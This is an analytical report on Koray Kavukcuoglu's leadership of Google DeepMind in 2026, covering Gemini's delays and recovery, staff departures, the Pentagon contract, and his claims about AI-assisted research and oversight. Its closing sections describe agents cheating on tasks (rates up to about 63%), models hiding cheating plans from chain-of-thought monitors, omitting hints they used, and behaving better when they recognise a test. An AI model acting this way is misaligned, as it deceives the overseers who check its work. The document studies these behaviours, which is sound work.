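Martin Peers wrote in The Information that the news "doesn't mean much", because Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day while Hassabis was its public face. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, who told Semafor that he had been handing Gemini and the consumer AI strategy to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year. They said that nobody had pushed Hassabis out and that he had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive. Reporters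 at three outlets, apparently using different sources, agree that the handover began well before August, so this timing is fairly secure.

The engineers who spoke to Fortune were more worried about the lab than about who ran it. Three of them said that power was moving from London to Mountain View, and that without its own chief executive the lab was losing some of its independence and becoming more like an ordinary part of Google. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".

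A Google spokesperson told Fortune that power was not shifting to Mountain View, that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

The engineers have the better evidence about who makes the decisions, since the executive with the final say works in Mountain View and reports to Google's chief executive. At a lab-wide meeting on 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu also told staff that several non-technical teams would move out of DeepMind and into Google's corporate structure, according to two of Cai's sources. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about the structural changes.

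It is harder to judge whether researchers have lost autonomy. The leaders said at the same meeting that daily work would not change. But some people who reported to the departing leaders had been unusually free to do research unrelated to training Gemini, and Google did not immediately say what would happen to their teams.

Other accounts address motives, but on thinner evidence. The Next Web cites the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who wrote that people close to DeepMind suspected a falling-out in which Kavukcuoglu had outmanoeuvred Hassabis. The site calls this informed speculation. OODA Loop's *Google's AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind's Hassabis steps aside* summarises a press report citing a dozen people familiar with the company. It says the overhaul strengthened Brin's influence after executives had become frustrated with Hassabis, and that Kavukcuoglu has a desk beside Brin's.

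In *The messy politics behind Google's big AI shakeup*, an article for The Verge, Field (2026) reports another possible reason for Hassabis's change of role. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog The Midas Project, suggested to her that Google's contract with the Pentagon may have contributed. Hassabis signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, but he has given other reasons for stepping back, and Johnston offered no direct evidence.

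One person told Reuters that Google Cloud's senior leaders welcomed Kavukcuoglu's appointment as good for sales. Another said they expected it to ease their disputes with DeepMind over Google's limited supply of AI chips, which DeepMind needs to train models and Google Cloud needs for its customers.

### A late model and a gap in coding

Kavukcuoglu's most urgent problem was Gemini 3.5 Pro, the lab's next flagship model. Google presented it in May 2026 and promised to release it the following month. The company missed that deadline and another in mid-July. Nolan counts three missed deadlines but names only these two. Two people told Reuters that Google had delayed the model because internal tests showed it still trailed its rivals in areas such as coding.

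Coding mattered because AI companies had begun to sell agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and many agents work by writing and running programs. Albergotti estimated that by August Google's models were about six months behind the best at coding.

The decline was recent. Earlier in 2026, The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the Gemini model had scored 57 points, four more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It also came first in the index's category for coding by agents. The index, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, combined ten benchmarks into one score. By August, Artificial Analysis's chief executive, Micah Hill-Smith, ranked Google's strongest available model behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

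One engineer told Fortune that many of the mistakes began in the summer of 2025, when Google focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Two of Reuters' sources blamed a shortage of computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders, which left coding with too few resources. If the dates in these accounts are right, Kavukcuoglu was already overseeing model development at the time, so he only partly inherited the delays and the weakness in coding, and he shares responsibility for them with Hassabis and the technical leads.

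### Departures, the Pentagon contract and the union

The lab had also lost many of its best-known researchers. In one week in June, Shazeer left for OpenAI and AlphaFold's John Jumper left for Anthropic. Two other AlphaFold veterans, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also joined Anthropic. Reuters had named Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals as Gemini's three co-leads, and all of them had now left.

Staff told Fortune that rivals were recruiting aggressively and that some colleagues wanted shares in companies about to go public. They also described burnout and frustration at falling behind, and one engineer reported working 60-hour weeks for a long period. Google denies having a retention crisis. According to InternetUA's *Деміс Гассабіс передає оперативне керівництво Google DeepMind* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian report, the company said turnover among its AI staff was lower in the first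 half of 2026 than a year earlier. Both accounts may be accurate, since overall turnover can fall while the most senior people leave.

A dispute over military work had been growing since February 2025, when Google revised its published principles to remove a commitment not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 Google signed a contract that lets the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at the lab, resigned in June and gave the contract as his reason.

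OpenAI, Microsoft and others signed similar agreements, while Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Google has said it supports the principle that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. Some of its staff doubt that the contract enforces this. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

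The contract also prompted some London staff to start a union drive in May, which Nolan describes as the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, the UK's public conciliation service. The two sides then disagreed about which employees the union should represent. Some staff feared that American managers would be less willing to compromise, though a Google spokesperson said the company would negotiate in good faith.

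Kavukcuoglu has made no known public statement on the Pentagon contract or the union. A spokesperson gave Google's replies to Fortune on the union, and the passage of Kavukcuoglu's August memo that Axios published mentions neither dispute. Executives often leave legal and labour matters to the company, so his silence is weak evidence of his opinions. Staff cannot tell from his public statements whether he would handle either dispute differently from Hassabis.

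### The first Gemini 4 models

Google's position improved in the autumn of 2026, when it introduced four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. On 28 October one of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026). Only selected users had access to Carbon at that point.

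Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November and ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis (November 2026) also found that Neon performed about as well as Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at roughly half the cost per task. On these tests, Google had largely closed the coding gap that had troubled it in the summer.

The move from first place to third does not show that Google slipped back within three weeks, because Carbon and Neon are different models and Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 between their launches. The index also seems to have changed. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of AI models, added scores from version 5.0 of the index on 1 November and stored those from version 4.3.2 separately. The October and mid-November rankings may therefore be based on different tests.

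It is uncertain how much of the recovery is due to Kavukcuoglu, because work on Gemini 4 began before his promotion. Hassabis praised the model's progress in his farewell message of 5 August, and The Decoder's *Google DeepMind loses both its CEO and chief scientist* described it that month as a "much larger" model already in training. Dean and Vinyals, who left on the day Kavukcuoglu took over, probably helped shape it. Google also planned up to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026, more than two and a half times the figure it had expected for 2025. Brin had been pressing staff to move faster since at least April. Kavukcuoglu has said that AI that helps build its successors is a major factor in the gains.

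By 5 August, Kavukcuoglu had been in charge of model development for more than a year, so he probably influenced Gemini 4 from an early stage. Counting only what happened after that date would give him too little credit for Gemini 4 and too little blame for Gemini 3.5 Pro. In August he gained the final say over the lab's decisions, and the effects of that will be easier to see in models that Google began planning after he took over.

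## What he has said about AGI, self-improving AI and human oversight

Shortly after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that the company did not yet have "the recipe of how to build" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a very broad range of intellectual tasks, as quoted in Telecomlive's *Google DeepMind CTO Koray Kavukcuoglu on AI capabilities*. He said this was because AGI is still a research problem. Without a recipe, a lab still has to find out what the remaining steps are, so it can't estimate when it will finish.

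By January 2026, OODA Loop's *Google's Koray Kavukcuoglu* had summarised what seems to be the same interview. It emphasised Google's practical advantages in owning the chips and data centres that AI research needs and being able to release a new model straight to a huge customer base.

### Products as the measure of AGI

In his first interviews as head of the lab, Kavukcuoglu talked a lot about products. Montti (2026) reported on 2 September, in *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent*, that Gemini was moving beyond answering questions to helping people get things done. At a conference in San Francisco, Kavukcuoglu discussed Google's AI strategy and the arrival of autonomous systems with Jessica Lessin, founder of the news site The Information. The site billed the conversation as *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*.

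In September he also said that Gemini 4 was in an early phase of post-training, the stage that refines a model's behaviour after its main training, and that he hoped to release it well before the end of the year. The first Gemini 4 model came out on 13 October, so this forecast was more accurate than Google's dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

Kavukcuoglu explained his view of AGI more fully on Google DeepMind's podcast in November. Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*, gives a German account of the episode based on a summary by The Decoder, so it conveys his arguments but not his exact words. He said that no benchmark would ever show when AGI had arrived, because none captures the core of intelligence. In his view, AGI begins when people trust everyday products enough to leave decisions to them, much as they do with colleagues.

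He also said that the lab was giving up separate teams for projects such as AlphaFold and nuclear fusion, and now relied on one general approach for both science and products. Much of his reputation comes from the older, specialised kind of system. He said each generation of Gemini is still built by hand as a one-off, which fits his earlier remark about the missing recipe. He acknowledged that models can still make flowing water or a collision look right without representing the physics exactly.

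Trust has some merit as a measure because researchers can observe how often people delegate decisions, and daily use exposes faults that a fixed test misses. But trust also depends on habit, price and marketing, and people can rely on an untrustworthy system. The measure is also convenient for a company that sells AI products.

Meredith Ringel Morris and other Google DeepMind researchers had argued in *Levels of AGI* (2023) that a definition should instead depend on what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. They reasoned that legal and social obstacles can delay deployment even when a system is capable enough. By Kavukcuoglu's measure, such a delay would also postpone AGI.

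### AI that helps to build the next Gemini

On the podcast, Kavukcuoglu said that AI agents now control some of the lab's computing capacity and use it to plan, run and evaluate experiments for the next Gemini model. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agents decide which experiments to run and manage the budgets for them. In a simple experiment, an agent might change the mix of training data, train a small model on it, compare that model with one trained on the original mix, and use the result to choose the next test.

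This is a limited form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design, train and debug their own successors. In the full form, AI would improve itself in a continuing loop. Kavukcuoglu said the lab had not reached that point. In Faisal's account, he called it "still far away", while Schock's milder wording suggests only that it is some way off.

A few days later, in a Financial Times interview published on 29 November, he described the limited form of recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls it a "significant factor" in the lab's improved competitive position.

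Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that AI helps researchers design model architectures, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu credited this help with better models and a faster launch schedule, but did not claim that the process ran on its own. The two November interviews are therefore consistent if "recursive self-improvement" means the limited form described in the second.

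His explanation for the faster launches is plausible but incomplete. He had also said on the podcast that teams were already working on Gemini's successors in parallel, which could produce a run of launches like Gemini 4's even if no team worked faster than before.

### What the Argon safety report found

Google had examined the same question in October, when it assessed Argon, the first Gemini 4 model. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that some components of this work are becoming automated, but humans remain involved.

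Decrypt covered the report in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The lab's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, and Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

According to The News International, AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes with roughly that level of AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. Yet around 88% of code changes needed repeated human guidance or contributions. If both percentages cover the same set of changes, at least 79% involved both heavy use of AI and repeated human input.

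Faster programming does not necessarily make research much faster. Suppose a round of research takes 40 days, with 10 spent writing code and 30 spent on training runs, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding five times faster, those 10 days shrink to 2 and the round takes 32 days. The lab completes only 25% more rounds in the same time. If people need three extra days to check the AI's code, the gain falls to about 14%.

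### Can both accounts be right?

Different definitions explain much of the conflict. "End-to-end" acceleration means the whole process, from an idea to a better model, has become faster. Kavukcuoglu was talking about help with parts of that process, and the report describes such help too.

AI could also be a major cause of progress without speeding it up. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab has to do more and more work to keep a steady pace. AI may now be doing some of that extra work, in which case progress would have slowed without it. Neither Decrypt's account of the report nor the coverage of his interview contains evidence for or against this.

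The difference in dates explains less. The interview appeared 47 days after Argon's launch, and the coding figures run only to September, so the lab's agents may have improved since then. But large models take months to develop, and work on the later Gemini 4 models was probably well under way when Google published the report, so a sudden change in October or November could have affected only the final stages.

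He was also discussing several models, while the report dealt mainly with one. AI may have contributed more to Carbon than to Argon, which would help explain Carbon's higher score on the Artificial Analysis index. But Carbon may equally have been a larger model or had more computing power, and the index does not measure why one model scores higher than another.

The report and Kavukcuoglu's interview still conflict about Argon itself. According to Decrypt, the report gave two reasons for the model's above-trend score, and AI assistance was not one of them. The report is the stronger evidence because it draws on a capability index and records of code changes, while The News International's account of the interview includes no measurement of the effect he claims. Both come from Google, however. The company has reason to understate rapid acceleration in a safety report, where it would raise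 awkward questions about whether to release the model, and to overstate self-improvement in a newspaper interview, where it makes the lab look like a leader.

Outside research supports a cautious reading of Kavukcuoglu's claim. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "no", based on early evidence from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly in public models and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). AI can become much more useful to researchers without being able to replace them. Kavukcuoglu's claim is credible as a description of that kind of help, but he has not shown that it sped up the lab's progress.

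### The promise to keep human oversight

In the same Financial Times interview, Kavukcuoglu said that Google would not completely give up human oversight. His reason, according to 观点新媒体's *谷歌DeepMind：递归式自我改进推动模型能力跃升* (2026), a Chinese news report, was to prevent AI far more capable than humans from getting out of control. The News International's account does not include his views on how likely such a loss of control is or on regulation.

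He described one safeguard on the podcast. Before acting, the agents write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which is known as a chain of thought. DeepMind deliberately does not reward the content of this reasoning during training, because doing so could teach a model to write whatever scored well. This should make the reasoning a more accurate account of what an agent plans to do, so that people can check the plan before the agent acts.

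Good evidence supports this design. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model learned to hide the plan and often went on cheating. DeepMind's policy avoids that kind of penalty.

A model's written reasoning may be incomplete. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer who relies on the written reasoning can still miss something that influenced a decision.

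Kavukcuoglu's account also omits much of what an outsider would need to judge the safeguard. Faisal points out that the lab has not said how much computing capacity the agents control. The podcast account does not specify which experiments the agents may run, which steps need human approval or how often people review the work. Reviewers who read the reasoning only after a problem appears cannot stop an action beforehand.

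The promise not to give up oversight "completely" is also weak. A lab could keep it whether people guided 88% of its code changes or only 5%. Even the current 88% figure is hard to interpret, because a person may still have given a single instruction or done a final check on the other 12% of changes. A firmer commitment would name the decisions that stay with people, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model.

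Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the Argon report assesses the model against the framework, including for loss of control. In the available accounts of his November interviews, Kavukcuoglu does not connect his promise to any of these thresholds or name a test result that would lead him to delay a model. The known reason for Gemini 3.5 Pro's delay was that the model trailed its competitors, so the delay is little evidence of when he would slow down for safety.

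Kavukcuoglu measures AGI by whether people are willing to leave decisions to AI, so success by his measure means less human checking, at least in everyday use. He could, without contradiction, want customers to delegate more and his researchers to keep a close watch on the agents that build Gemini. But those researchers use AI too, and their trust in the agents will probably grow in the same way.

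### Gray Swan's tests of cheating

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. The results bear on how much checking such agents need.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
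| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Neon cheated far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but ten times as often as OpenAI's model. The gap between the two Google models is encouraging, but it does not prove that the lab's training methods have improved, because Flash belongs to Google's line of faster, cheaper models as well as to an earlier generation.

Cheating matters particularly when an agent does research. An agent told to improve a model might raise the model's test score without making it better, and the lab could then build the false improvement into the next Gemini. If agents cheated at the rates Gray Swan found and reviewers caught three-quarters of the cases, about 2 false results in 100 experiments would get past the reviewers with Neon and about 16 with Flash. Nobody has shown that these rates carry over to DeepMind's own experiments, where the agents,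 tasks and safeguards may differ.

The tests support Kavukcuoglu's position that oversight is still necessary, since even Google's newer model cheated in about one run in twelve. They do not measure whether his form of oversight works. To test that, someone would have to plant known cases of cheating in the lab's research and count how many the reviewers caught before the agents acted. A low cheating rate could also be misleading if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Google's Argon report examines cheating and, separately, models' awareness of being evaluated.
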